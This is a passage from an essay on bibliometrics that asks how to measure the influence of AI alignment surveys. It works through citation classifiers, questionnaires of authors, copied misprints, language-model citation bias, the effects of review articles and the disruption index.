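Random guessing would have a precision of about 0.15, the share of important citations in the data. Comparing abstracts therefore didn't help, which suggests that working on the same topic as an earlier paper doesn't mean building on it. Using all the features together gave a precision of about 0.65, so about one in three citations that the software labeled important were not.

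Most of these features put surveys at a disadvantage. Authors seldom write "we used" about a survey or include one in a table of experimental results, and they may mention it only once, in the introduction. The definition also puts surveys at a disadvantage, because it covers using or extending a work, and a survey often has no method or data to use.

The label also depends on having the citing paper's text. Semantic Scholar's help page, *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, says some influential papers may lack the label because the service can't get the full text. The page refers readers to the 2015 paper for the approach and gives no accuracy figure for the current model.

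### Twelve out of 331

The April 2026 record that gives 331 citations for the survey by Ji and colleagues also lists 12 highly influential ones:

$$\frac{12}{331} \approx 3.6\%$$

The survey's ratio is about a quarter of the 14.6% of citations that experts called important in the 2015 data. The gap is larger in the fairer comparison with the software's own labels, since the software would have marked about 20% of those citations as important, including false positives. A screenshot in the 2015 paper shows the software marking two of the ten citations of a paper on a language-processing method as important, also 20%. So the survey's ratio looks low compared with papers in the software's original field, where many of the cited works are parsers, taggers and other tools that people can use directly.

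Ratios for other papers in the sample would be a better comparison, but the only other record, for the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists 21 highly influential citations and a total of zero. If the 21 is correct, the agenda has nearly twice as many highly influential citations as the Ji survey, but it had also been out nearly twice as long, so both papers gained about 0.4 a month. This is only weak evidence that agendas might do relatively well on this measure, because the record's total is clearly wrong.

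The count of 12 highly influential citations is hard to reconcile with the software's published accuracy. Of the 465 citations in the 2015 data, 68 were important. To find 90% of those at a precision of 0.65, the software would label about 94 citations as important, and about 33 of those labels would be wrong, which is 8% of the 397 incidental citations. At the same error rate, the Ji survey would have about 27 citations labeled highly influential even if every citation of it were incidental.

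Semantic Scholar may have made the label stricter since 2015, or it may lack the full text of many citing papers. The software may also make fewer mistakes with surveys, because a single mention in an introduction is easy to recognise as incidental. Missing text alone could make a large difference. If Semantic Scholar had the text of only half the citing papers, the relevant ratio would be 12 out of about 165, or 7%.

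Small differences between ratios wouldn't mean much either. If another survey had 20 highly influential citations out of 331, its ratio would be 6%, but a gap of eight citations between surveys of this size could easily be due to chance.

A survey with a low ratio can also have considerable influence, because casual citations lower the ratio without reducing that influence. Suppose 60 papers by alignment specialists cite a survey and 12 of them rely on it heavily, for a ratio of 20%. The survey then becomes well known, and 271 papers from medicine, law and education cite it for a definition. The ratio falls to 3.6%, although the same 12 papers still rely on it. The number of highly influential citations is therefore more informative than the ratio, provided it is compared with the number for papers of similar age.

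Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) also found direct evidence that a paper's text often doesn't show what influenced it. In *MUSES*, they asked authors which works had shaped or inspired their papers, and separately used a classifier to find passages that describe building on a work's ideas, framing or methods. Among the works that authors named and that had citing text available, the classifier found such a passage for only 7.6%.

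If Semantic Scholar's label missed influential works that often, 12 labelled citations could mean about 158 influential ones, nearly half of the survey's total. I wouldn't treat 158 as an estimate, because the two classifiers use different definitions and some of the 12 may be false positives, but it shows that the 3.6% figure doesn't rule out a much larger share.

The label can also exaggerate influence. A citation is more likely to get it when the two papers share an author, and the Ji survey's record lists 25 people. Shared authorship is a reasonable signal because researchers often extend their own earlier work, but some of the 12 could be later papers by the survey's own authors. Reading the 12 papers would take an afternoon or two and would show what the label means here better than adjusting the ratio would.

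### Six citing passages

The six passages below illustrate different types of citation. They come from papers found in searches for research on AI safety, its surveys and its history, so they can't show how common each type is. That would require a random sample of all the papers that cite a survey.

The labels in the table come from applying the published definitions by hand, and a classifier might well disagree with some of them.

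| Citing paper | Cited paper | Six functions | SciCite | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | Amodei agenda | Background | Background | Incidental |
| Roytburg and Miller | Amodei agenda | Background | Background | Incidental |
| Wang and colleagues | Casper survey | Background | Background | Incidental |
| Shi and colleagues | Ji survey | Comparison or contrast | Background | Incidental |
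| *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* | Ji survey | Uses | Method | Important |
| *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* | Ji survey | Extension | Background or method | Important |

Ngo and colleagues cite the Amodei agenda as one of four works supporting a single general remark, so the citation is almost purely perfunctory.

Roytburg and Miller (December 2025) also cite the agenda as background, but they make more use of it. In a section on the history of AI safety, they cite it alone to support the statement that it turned philosophical worries into a technical research programme. They list all five of its problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system getting a high score in a way its designers didn't intend), scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. Later they compare scalable oversight with accountability in AI ethics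 without citing the agenda, so software that counts mentions would miss that second use.

They also claim that alignment, control and interpretability research emerged from the agenda. They offer no evidence for this explicit claim of influence, and for alignment the dates are wrong. *On the Essence and Prospect* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) dates the first formal discussion of aligning a superintelligent system's values to 2014, two years before the agenda appeared. A citing author can sincerely credit a famous paper with starting work that it only made better known.

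Roytburg and Miller also used surveys in a way that a citation classifier would probably overlook. To find papers on safety and ethics among 102,329 conference papers, they wrote 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand after reading several "fundamental surveys" in both fields. The passage describing this step doesn't name the surveys, even though they helped determine which papers the study counted as safety research. This is a more substantial use than most of those that come with a citation.

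The review by Wang and colleagues covers methods for aligning large models. It cites a "Casper et al., 2023" four times, almost certainly the survey of RLHF, since one of the passages is about RLHF's unsolved problems. The four citations have quite different jobs:

- Together with another work, it supports the remark that large models pose open challenges.
- It supports the general statement that misalignment can lead to harm.
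- It backs up the point that alignment training needs a lot of human-labelled data, which is slow and laborious to produce.
- It supports the judgement that two problems with RLHF, interpretability and loopholes in the stated goal, remain unsolved.

Four mentions in different parts of a paper would count toward the "highly influential" label, and *MasterSet* treats such repetition as a sign of dependence. But almost any alignment survey could have supported the first two statements. The last two depend more on what Casper and colleagues found when they reviewed the evidence, though Wang and colleagues organise their discussion around seven challenges of their own. I'd call this moderate use, though the number of mentions makes it look stronger.

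Shi and colleagues cite the Ji survey to explain how their own survey differs from it. New surveys routinely cite most earlier ones for this purpose. In a field that produces many surveys, these citations could account for a noticeable part of a survey's total, but they mostly reflect how many surveys are being written. SciCite has no category that fits them well, because its comparison category is for comparisons of results.

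Only the two remaining papers rely on the Ji survey's categories. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* builds its whole argument on them and uses a survey more extensively than any of the other five papers. Its citation could still count as background under SciCite's rules, which generally treat extending earlier work as background.

### When a background citation sets the terms

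One could object that this approach is biased against surveys, because their main contribution is to describe a field's problems and how they fit together. Authors usually cite surveys for this at the beginning of a paper, where classifiers label the citations as background. A survey could therefore organise a whole field's thinking and still receive only background citations.

I think the objection is right about the categories. Cohan and colleagues deliberately merged motivation with background, so "many people study alignment" and "we study this problem because the survey identified it as neglected" get the same label in SciCite. The definition by Valenzuela and colleagues has the same effect, because it counts a citation as incidental unless the citing paper uses or extends the work. Neither scheme can therefore show that a survey's background citations are perfunctory.

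Roytburg and Miller's introduction to AI safety illustrates the objection well. A newcomer who first learns about the subject through the agenda's five problems may come to think that safety consists of those five. Deception and power-seeking, which Ngo and colleagues emphasise, aren't among them, so the newcomer might consider these topics less central, which could affect what they decide to study.

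A survey might affect only how a newcomer writes a paper's introduction. Borrowing a survey's terms counts as influence on research direction only if the authors would otherwise have chosen different problems, methods or concepts. Many authors choose a topic and then look for a respectable way to introduce it. A research group that already planned to work on reward hacking can cite a survey in its first sentence without the survey having changed anything else in the paper.

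The result in *MUSES* also doesn't imply that background citations are usually influential. Most influential works may look like background in the text even if very few of the works that look like background are influential. Suppose a survey has 1,000 citations and influenced 50 of the citing papers. If the text shows this influence in 7.6% of cases, about 4 of the 50 citations will look like use and 46 will look like background. If 900 of the other 950 citations also look like background, only 46 of the 946 background citations, or about 5%, reflect influence. The objection shows that some influence is hidden among the background citations, but not how much.

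A survey's distinctive vocabulary can help show whether a citing paper used the survey or only mentioned it as background. "Reward hacking" and "distributional shift" are now so common that an author could have picked them up anywhere, but "forward alignment" and "backward alignment" are much more closely tied to the Ji survey. If researchers who cite the survey use these last two terms to choose what to test or to organise their results, the survey has at least affected how they carried out the work. It probably hasn't if the terms appear only in the introduction.

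Even the distinctive terms can mislead, because authors may keep a term but change its meaning, as *A Statistical Case* does with "backward alignment". A word count would treat that paper as using the survey's concept, although it borrows mostly the name.

The paper by Anwar and colleagues would suit a stricter test because it lists more than 200 specific research questions. One could look for later papers that answer one of them, check whether anyone was already working on that question before April 2024, and see how the later papers cite the list. The typical citation would probably be a sentence such as "Anwar and colleagues identify this problem as open," which counts as background under SciCite's rules. A doctoral student who might have found a dissertation topic in the list would write the same sentence as one who came across the list after finishing the experiments.

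## Surveys of authors and experiments: how references are chosen

A paper's author is the person most likely to know whether a survey shaped the paper or only helped to introduce it. Researchers have asked thousands of authors about their references, and have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on authors' honesty or memory, such as errors copied from one reference list to another. More recently, they have begun studying how language models choose references, because authors now use these models to draft literature reviews.

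### How much influence authors report

For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues collected answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 references. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers from 2015 and asked each about two references in their own paper. They chose the first reference from papers published in 2000, 2005 or 2010, sampling every percentile of the citation ranking to include plenty of little-cited work. The second came from the same reference list. The fifteen fields included electrical engineering, telecommunications, linguistics and oncology, but not computer science.

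The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?"

| Answer | Meaning | Share of references |
|---|---|---|
| Very minor or minor | The paper would have been very similar without the reference, or the reference affected only a small part | 53.6% |
| Moderate | The reference affected an important part, for example by prompting an extra analysis | About 29% |
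| Major or very major | The reference affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, or motivated the whole project | 17.6% |

Citations of highly cited papers were more likely to reflect major influence. In a model that allowed for differences between authors, the probability of major influence was 6.2% for a paper with one citation, 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 and 20.6% for a paper with 10,000. Among papers with up to 100 citations, the count made little difference in many fields. The average rating rose by only about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale with a hundredfold increase in citations.

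The ratio between famous and obscure papers is more informative than the percentages. Authors reported major influence for 17.6% of all references, which is more than the model predicts even for a paper with 1,000 citations. This is probably because the model describes a typical author, while a minority of authors report major influence much more often.

If the survey by Ji and colleagues matched the overall share, about 58 of its 331 citations would reflect major influence, nearly five times the 12 that Semantic Scholar labels highly influential. That assumption is doubtful because the sampling didn't separate reviews from research articles, and a famous paper that introduces a laboratory method can shape later work in ways a survey can't. The advantage of highly cited papers might be smaller or absent among surveys.

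### What seeing a citation count changes

Good papers presumably attract both more citations and closer reading, so a paper's citation count itself may not affect its influence. To test whether it affects readers' opinions, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed each reference's citation count and rank in its field on a randomly chosen 15% of the questionnaires, before the author rated the reference's quality. The other authors saw neither.

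For papers in the bottom half of the ranking, authors who saw the count rated overall quality about 3 percentile points lower, and novelty, significance and generalisability 3.6 to 4.9 points lower. The drop in perceived validity was too small to distinguish from chance. For papers in the top half, seeing the count made no substantial difference.

Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that showing citation counts lowers the perceived quality of roughly 90% of papers, though the coefficients in the study's *Supplementary information* imply a figure closer to 85%. The effects were small, but the experiment probably understates them, because participants had already cited these papers and many may have known their citation counts. If the result carries over to survey papers, a well-known survey benefits mainly because its less cited rivals look worse.

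The experiment tests only the first causal step. Authors also knew the contents of highly cited papers better, but this is a correlation, because the study did not randomly assign which papers they read closely. The abstract's claim that higher citation counts "lead to more meaningful engagement" goes further than the experiment supports, since participants had already read and cited the papers and published their own work. Teplitskiy and colleagues say that the later causal steps need more work.

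An earlier abstract from the same team, *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* (2018), reported nearly the opposite. In its preliminary findings, authors knew famous references less well than obscure ones, and highly and rarely cited works had equal influence per citation. The 2022 analysis is much fuller and deserves more weight, but I'd be cautious about a modest correlation that changed so much between the two reports.

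### When authors find a reference

A cited paper can't have influenced decisions the citing author made before finding it. For example, someone who first comes across the Ji survey while drafting an introduction can't have chosen their topic because of it.

In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the 2022 paper, surveyed authors said they had found 58.2% of their references before the project or in its early stages, and the rest during analysis, drafting or peer review. They knew late discoveries less well and reported less influence from them. References found during drafting scored about one point lower on each five-point scale than those found before the project. Authors tended to find highly cited papers earlier, and more often through colleagues or talks.

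Surveys could do well or badly on this measure. A doctoral student new to alignment might read one before choosing a problem, while an experienced researcher might search for one just before submitting a paper, to support its opening sentence.

Early discovery also favours papers that are already well known. One reason, according to *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), is that researchers can't read everything relevant, so they use citation counts as a sign of quality.

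### Where self-reports mislead

Authors can overstate a reference's influence. Few people like telling a researcher that they barely looked at a paper they cited, and it may feel more respectable to say they were strongly influenced by a famous work than by an obscure one.

The answers can also understate a paper's influence. The questionnaires went out about three years after the papers appeared, by which time respondents could have forgotten where an idea came from. Survey papers are especially easy to forget because the definitions and lists of problems they supply soon feel like common knowledge. A researcher who learned from a survey paper that scalable oversight was an open problem may later remember choosing the topic independently.

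Teplitskiy and colleagues tested for one of these errors, exaggerating the influence of prestigious work. Reminding authors of a work's citation count should have increased any such exaggeration, but it had no measurable effect on the influence they reported. The test can't detect forgetting, or a tendency to overstate the influence of every reference equally. Only 15% of the people contacted finished the questionnaire, and they may have been the ones who remembered their references best.

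Other surveys suggest that authors admit to some shortcuts. *Literature practices* (Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos, 2019) surveyed 112 researchers in psychology and education, many of whom reported reading only parts of the sources they cited or relying on another paper's description of a source. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 46% of participants gave the popularity of a paper's authors as a reason for citing it, and 11% said they cited papers taken from someone else's reference list. The true share who copy references is higher if people are reluctant to admit it.

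### Misprints that spread

Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury found a way to estimate, without a survey, how often authors copy references from other papers. If two papers give the same wrong page number for a reference, one author probably copied it from the other, or both copied it from a third.

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, began with a physics paper that had about 4,300 citations. A citation database showed 196 misprinted references to it, but only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. They assumed that each new author finds the reference in a paper that already cites it. With probability $R$, the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference. In either case the author may add a new misprint. If $N$ is the number of citations, $T$ the total number of misprints and $D$ the number of different ones, then

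$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N-T}{N-D}$$

For this paper $R$ is about 0.22, or 0.17 after correcting for the limited number of citations. From these figures they concluded that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original.

They later extended the work to twelve well-known physics papers. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* reports estimates from the same formula ranging from 11% to 58%, and concludes overall that authors copy about 70 to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

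Copying a reference doesn't prove that the author skipped the paper. CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of a Princeton technology policy centre, makes this point from experience, as its writer had often read a paper one day and looked up its details elsewhere on another. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that, before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as writing one from the original, so someone with the original at hand had little reason to copy. They also thought that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the mistake. Their reply applies to some cases, but people don't always have a paper beside them when they write the bibliography.

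Their definition of a "reader" is also too broad, because it includes anyone who took the reference from the original or a trusted database, even if they read only the title.

Other objections change the numbers without removing the pattern:

- Authors sometimes repeat their own misprints. Allowing for this raises the simplest estimate for the first paper from 23% to 29%.
- The database introduced some errors itself. Of 88 misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury checked, 16 were correct in the original articles.
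- Some misprints are easier to make than others. But to explain 78 identical errors out of 196, one particular slip would need a probability of about 40%, which is hard to believe.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with authors' reports that 46% of references had at least moderate influence, since a paper is unlikely to have that much influence on authors who haven't read any of it. The two studies cover different papers, and some authors may have exaggerated, but I think the more likely explanation is that misprints are a much better measure of how people assemble reference lists than of whether they read the papers. This is even more true now that researchers can download a formatted reference with one click, whether or not they have read the work.

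Copying still matters for citation counts. Simkin and Roychowdhury reported that a simple model, in which each author cites three papers at random and copies a quarter of their references, reproduces the observed distribution of citations. An alignment survey cited in many introductions could gain citations in the same way, from authors who know it only from those introductions. Copying can also hide a survey's influence, because an author may take references from its bibliography without citing the survey itself.

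### References chosen by language models

A language model can choose references from memory, from a provided list, or from search results. Studies of these three situations reach different conclusions.

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba and colleagues (2024) removed the references from passages in machine learning conference papers and asked models such as GPT-4 to suggest the missing ones from memory. The suggestions resembled the human authors' choices but leaned more towards highly cited papers, even after adjustment for factors such as publication year and venue. A model with this bias would favour well-known surveys, at least once they had become common in its training data.

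In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (August 2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested how a model chooses references when signs of a paper's fame are hidden. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, invented new author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts and venues. Each of 120 prompts showed a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten.

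If a model had cited at random, the most cited tenth of the papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. Across eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that share ranged from 23.3% to 30.2%. Each model left 2 to 20 papers uncited, though each paper had appeared about 30 times.

The models mostly favoured the same papers, with an average correlation of at least 0.65 between their preferences. Even the best mixture of models left about 55% of the excess concentration in place. The preferences followed the content of the abstracts, favouring core methods and theory over applications, and they hardly changed when Alemohammad and colleagues had the abstracts reworded.

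Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices were no more concentrated than expected by chance. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the experts completed only 53 prompts, one person did 41 of them, and pooling several people's choices can hide individual preferences.

The concentration also depended on the limit of ten references. In pilot runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. A model has to be selective when writing a one-paragraph introduction but may include nearly everything in a long bibliography.

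Alemohammad and colleagues then ran eight of the models for 12 rounds, adding each round's 120 model-written papers to the collection. By the last round, the original 120 papers made up 8.3% of the 1,440 in the collection but received 15.6% of the citations. The chance that a model cited an original paper when shown it rose from 33% to 63% on average. Being cited didn't make a paper more likely to be shown again, so this rise reflects changing competition rather than a rich-get-richer loop.

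The experiment can't show how models treat alignment surveys, because it covered one technical topic and every paper had between 50 and 500 citations when Alemohammad and colleagues collected it. A preference for core methods might even make models less likely to suggest surveys. But thousands of authors using different models may still receive similar suggestions, so the survey suggested most often could gain many more citations than an equally good one.

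Asta, a tool that searches for papers and writes a report citing what it finds, spread its citations more evenly across papers than human authors did. It is made by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also runs Semantic Scholar. *Making AI citations count with Asta* (Atmakuri, Singh and Downey, 2025) compared Asta's citations with those in papers published over the same months of 2025. The 1% of papers that Asta cited most received 10.4% of its citations, while the 1% that human authors cited most received 23.2% of theirs.

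Atmakuri and colleagues work for Ai2 and are describing their own product, Asta, although they published a correction that made it look less impressive. The first version reported 9.2% against 30.6%. Asta had produced far fewer citations than human authors, which made its citations look more evenly spread than they were, so the corrected version compares equal numbers of citations. The comparison covers only papers that both Asta and human authors cited and that Asta can search in full. Including papers that Asta cannot search in full reduces the gap to 11.7% against 18.7%.

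Despite the even spread, Asta does cite famous work. The five papers it cites most are all landmarks of language processing, including OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which is also one of the most cited works in alignment. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that people may keep citing the same few classics in papers on any subject, whereas Asta includes a paper only if it helps to answer the user's question. If so, a tool like Asta would leave out the kind of citation that surveys often receive.

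Tools could therefore push a survey's count in either direction. If $P$ papers could cite it, a share $u$ of their authors rely on a tool, and the survey appears in a share $q_h$ of the papers written without the tool and $q_t$ of those written with it, then

$$C = P\left[(1-u)\,q_h + u\,q_t\right]$$

Suppose 1,000 papers could cite a survey, and 3% would do so if their authors chose references without a tool, giving 30 citations. If half the authors start using a tool that inserts the survey in 10% of their papers, the count rises to 65. If the tool instead searches for specific evidence and inserts the survey in only 1% of their papers, the count falls to 20. Either change could happen without any change in how much people read the survey.

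People could also read models' answers instead of surveys. A newcomer who asks a model to summarize RLHF's flaws may never open the survey by Casper and colleagues, even if the model used it to write the answer. The survey would then affect what the newcomer knows without being cited.

### Asking authors why they cite alignment surveys

None of the three author surveys above covers citations of alignment surveys. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied papers published in 2015, a year before the Amodei agenda, the oldest of the eleven papers in the sample. Klitzing and colleagues studied psychologists and education researchers. The third survey also predates the agenda.

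A suitable questionnaire could borrow most of its design from the 2022 study. Researchers would draw citing papers at random from the lists for all eleven works, drop self-citations, and contact authors within a few months of publication. Each author would answer the same questions about the cited survey and a second reference from the same paper, preferably an experimental paper of similar age and citation count. Comparing the answers would show whether authors treat surveys differently from other well-cited work.

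The questions could be:

- Who added the reference, and at what stage of the project did that person first see the survey?
- Where did the reference come from: a colleague, a search, another paper's reference list, a reviewer or a language model?
- Which parts of the survey did you read before you submitted the paper?
- Which problem, method or concept in your paper would have been different without the survey?
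- Which other reference could have replaced it in the same sentence?

The fourth question matters most for measuring influence on research direction. It should require authors to name the change, since ticking "major influence" is easy. Dated notes, funding applications or early drafts could then confirm or refute some answers. If a proposal from before the survey paper's release already contains the same research question, the paper didn't supply it.

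A study of any single survey paper would have few replies to work with. With the 15% completion rate of the 2022 study, the 331 papers citing the Ji survey would yield about 50 replies. If 17.6% of those reported major influence, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Narrowing it to five points would take roughly 220 replies from a large pool of citing papers, or nearly 1,500 invitations, so the study would need to cover several survey papers or persuade far more people to answer.

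The questionnaire would also need to include researchers who don't cite any of these surveys. Some will have read one as students, chosen a problem because of it and cited only the original papers.

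## Longitudinal studies: whether reviews redirect a field's attention

A survey can affect researchers who never read it if it changes which older papers other people cite and discuss. Questionnaires would miss most of this indirect influence, but longitudinal studies can detect it by comparing a literature before and after the survey appears.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021), which followed about 5.9 million articles in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. It counted only articles in Annual Reviews journals as reviews. These journals invite recognised experts to summarise a research area. The data included 6,495 such reviews, which together cited 509,325 of the articles.

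### What happens to the papers a review cites

McMahan and McFarland first asked whether a review brings the papers it cites more attention or less. Their model predicted each article's yearly citations from its age, journal, length, reference list and subject, and estimated how that number changed after an Annual Review cited the article. They left out citations from the reviews themselves.

Reviews cite papers that people already discuss, so comparing those papers with all others would be unfair. McMahan and McFarland therefore controlled for "reviewability", which is how often an article that a review left out appeared in reference lists with papers the review cited.

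For an average article, the first citation by a review was associated with about 11% fewer citations in each later year. The study reports a loss of about 30% after a third review, but it measures reviews on a logarithmic scale, which implies about 21%. The 11% is probably too low, because most articles in the data were never cited in an Annual Review and pull the average towards zero. Among articles that were cited in one, the median predicted loss was 38% per review.

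About 30% of the reviewed articles would be expected to see at least a small gain in citations. Citations would more than double for about 12% of that group, or fewer than 4% of all reviewed articles.

An earlier study by Lachance, Poirier and Larivière (2014), *The kiss of death?*, looked at biomedical papers from 1990 that reviews first cited in 1992 or 1995, and at how each paper's lifetime citations were spread over the years. It found no significant change after the review, whatever the paper's specialty or citation level, and no meaningful sign of an effect in clinical research either.

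The two studies differ in size and method, and a study of one year's papers could miss a small effect. They also seem to differ in what they count as a review. An invited article in an Annual Reviews journal carries unusual authority, while a general index includes many reviews that few people read. No direct replication of the 2021 result seems to exist, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

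Most of the sampled alignment surveys began as preprints written without an invitation from a journal. The 2014 result may be the better guide to a typical alignment survey, and the 2021 result to one that the field has come to treat as authoritative.

### One reference in place of many

The usual explanation for the loss is that authors cite one review instead of the original studies. McMahan and McFarland describe this as a review "poaching" citations from the papers it discusses.

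Substitution can also increase citations to a few studies, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose 100 new papers would each cite 4 of 20 original studies, with citations spread evenly so that each study receives 20. A review then singles out one study as the best example. Forty of the new papers now cite only the review and that study, while the other 60 cite the same studies they would have cited without the review.

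| | Citations without the review | Citations with the review |
|---|---|---|
| The study the review singles out | 20 | 52 |
| Each of the other 19 studies | 20 | 12 |
| The review | | 40 |

Nineteen studies lose 40% of their citations and one gains 160%. The 100 new papers could still contain the same research in both cases, because only their reference lists have changed.

Researchers cite a review in place of original studies only when they have some reason to keep their reference lists short. Where a conference sets no limit on references, they can cite the survey by Casper and colleagues along with every original study of RLHF's flaws. Alignment surveys may therefore take fewer citations from original work than reviews in print journals did. The decline in reviews' citation advantage that Smyth and Cunningham report could have a similar effect, since a review that is cited less often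 replaces fewer citations to original work.

### How the literature's connections change

McMahan and McFarland also studied which papers other researchers cite together. For each review, they built a network of the papers in its reference list, linking two papers if a third paper cited both. They compared this network in the seven years before the review and the seven years after.

Two measures summarise the shape of the co-citation network. Average path length is the typical number of steps from one paper to another, where a step counts as shorter if the two papers it links are often cited together. Clustering is how often a paper's neighbours are also neighbours of each other.

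Fields that are about to get a review may already be changing, so McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles published elsewhere. They matched on the size and shape of the network, the age of the references and how often those references had been cited. The matched articles were either reviews not labeled as such or broad interventions in a field.

| Change after an Annual Review, relative to the comparison papers | All other articles | Matched articles |
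|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 0.145 standard deviations shorter | 0.109 shorter |
| Clustering | 0.208 standard deviations lower | 0.070 lower |

Before the review, the typical literature consisted of tight groups with a few papers linking them. Afterwards, it looked more like a few hubs with many papers connected mainly to them. The papers most likely to become hubs were already central and had connected separate groups. One example is a 1997 review of climate models that include economics and politics. After it was published, the purely atmospheric papers it cited no longer formed a cluster, and researchers increasingly cited them together with the economic and political work.

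Matching removed two-thirds of the difference in clustering, so much of the change would probably have happened without the reviews. Some of the remaining difference could also have arisen without them, because editors may invite a review when a field is about to consolidate, and McMahan and McFarland didn't match fields on growth rate. Growth alone can concentrate attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects and found that when a field publishes very many new papers, its central works tend to remain central.

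McMahan and McFarland repeated the analysis excluding papers that cited the review, and got nearly identical results. They take this as a sign that reviews shape a field beyond their direct readers. But the same results would also be expected if the field was changing mostly for other reasons. A stronger effect among papers that cite the review would have been more convincing evidence of influence.

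The study also covers only papers that existed before each review, so it can show that researchers redistributed their attention among older papers, but not that they started working on different problems. McMahan (2021) points out in a blog post about the findings, *Does research being in a review article cannibalize your citations*, that reviewers choose exemplary papers according to their own opinions, and that this can reinforce existing barriers of gender or race. A survey could thus affect whose work people cite without changing the research itself.

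### The disruption index

The disruption index is a popular way to look for new directions in citation data. It starts from the idea that a paper which changes a field's course makes its predecessors less necessary, so later authors cite it without citing them. For a given focal paper,

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references, and $n_k$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. The index runs from −1 to 1.

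Take an invented survey with $n_i = 60$, $n_j = 30$ and $n_k = 110$:

$$D = \frac{60 - 30}{60 + 30 + 110} = \frac{30}{200} = 0.15$$

That would be an extremely high score. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) calculated the index for 42 million articles and found a median slightly below zero. Nobel Prize-winning papers average only about 0.1, although Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96.

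But in the invented case, the 60 papers might all come from medicine or law and cite the survey for a definition of alignment. Their authors wouldn't cite the survey's references because they don't know them or have no use for them. They would be citing the survey in place of a literature they would otherwise have skipped or cited through another convenient source. The survey would then score 0.15 without having changed anyone's research.

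Now suppose those 60 authors read the survey closely, followed up its references and cited one original study each. They move from $n_i$ to $n_j$, and the score becomes

$$D = \frac{0 - 90}{0 + 90 + 110} = -0.45$$

More careful reading has turned a very high score into a very low one.

This is a common problem with the index. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, looked at 165 million citations that count as disruptive because the citing paper cites none of the cited paper's references. In 74% of cases, the citing paper also cited nothing else that had cited the same work. Fang and Evans call these generalizational citations and think they mostly show authors using a work as a ready-made component. On average, a paper mentions such a work 1.31 times, compared with 1.59 times for a work it cites as a foundation.

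In a test with at least ten years of citations, the disruption index ranked review articles higher on average than the original research they reviewed. The index is meant to measure new directions, so it should have ranked the original research higher.

Fang and Evans propose a foundation index instead. It counts the later papers that cite a work together with more of its successors than its predecessors. It is better at identifying original research, award-winning papers and papers that introduce concepts. It could still be misleading for alignment surveys, because new surveys routinely cite old ones. A paper that lists the Ji and Shi surveys together but cites none of the Ji survey's references would count as building on the Ji survey.

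Lin and colleagues defend the disruption index but argue that it measures only how far a paper has displaced its own most cited reference, usually by answering the same question better. Among highly disruptive papers with more than 100 citations, 52% shared a field with their most cited reference, compared with 1.4% expected by chance. If Lin and colleagues are right, a survey with a high score may have replaced an older overview as the usual one to cite.

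A survey's long reference list can also push its score toward zero, because a few famous papers on the list make $n_k$ very large. Suppose 10,000 later papers cite at least one of the Ji survey's references but not the survey. Even if none of the survey's 331 citing papers cited any of those references, its score would be only $331 / 10{,}331$, or about 0.03. Differences in scores between surveys and shorter agendas would therefore partly reflect differences in their bibliographies. Dropping $n_k$ and using $(n_i - n_j)/(n_i + n_j)$ avoids this problem and gives 0.33 in the first invented case, but it still can't distinguish a convenient reference from an influential one.

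The index is also fragile when two similar papers appear close together in time. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that if one of two joint discoveries cites the other, the citing paper's score can change from 1 to −1. The Shen and Ji surveys came out 34 days apart. If any version of the Ji survey cites the Shen survey, every later paper that cites both adds to the Ji survey's $n_j$ and lowers its score.

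Kim and colleagues suggest representing each paper by two points on a map of the whole citation network, one for the work it drew on and one for the work that followed. A large distance between them suggests that the paper changed the direction of research. After adjustment for citation counts, this measure still picked out Nobel Prize-winning papers, but the disruption index did not. The measure probably wouldn't solve the problem for surveys, because casual citations from medicine and law would also put the work that followed a survey far from its sources.

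### Influence in the words of later papers

All of these measures depend on somebody citing the survey. In 2010, Sean Gerrish and David Blei proposed the document influence model, which uses only the text and date of each paper.

The model first sorts the words in a collection into topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic's vocabulary can change from year to year. The model then asks which papers used words in a way that anticipated the change. In simplified form,

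$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \sum_d \ell_d\, x_d + \text{random drift}$$

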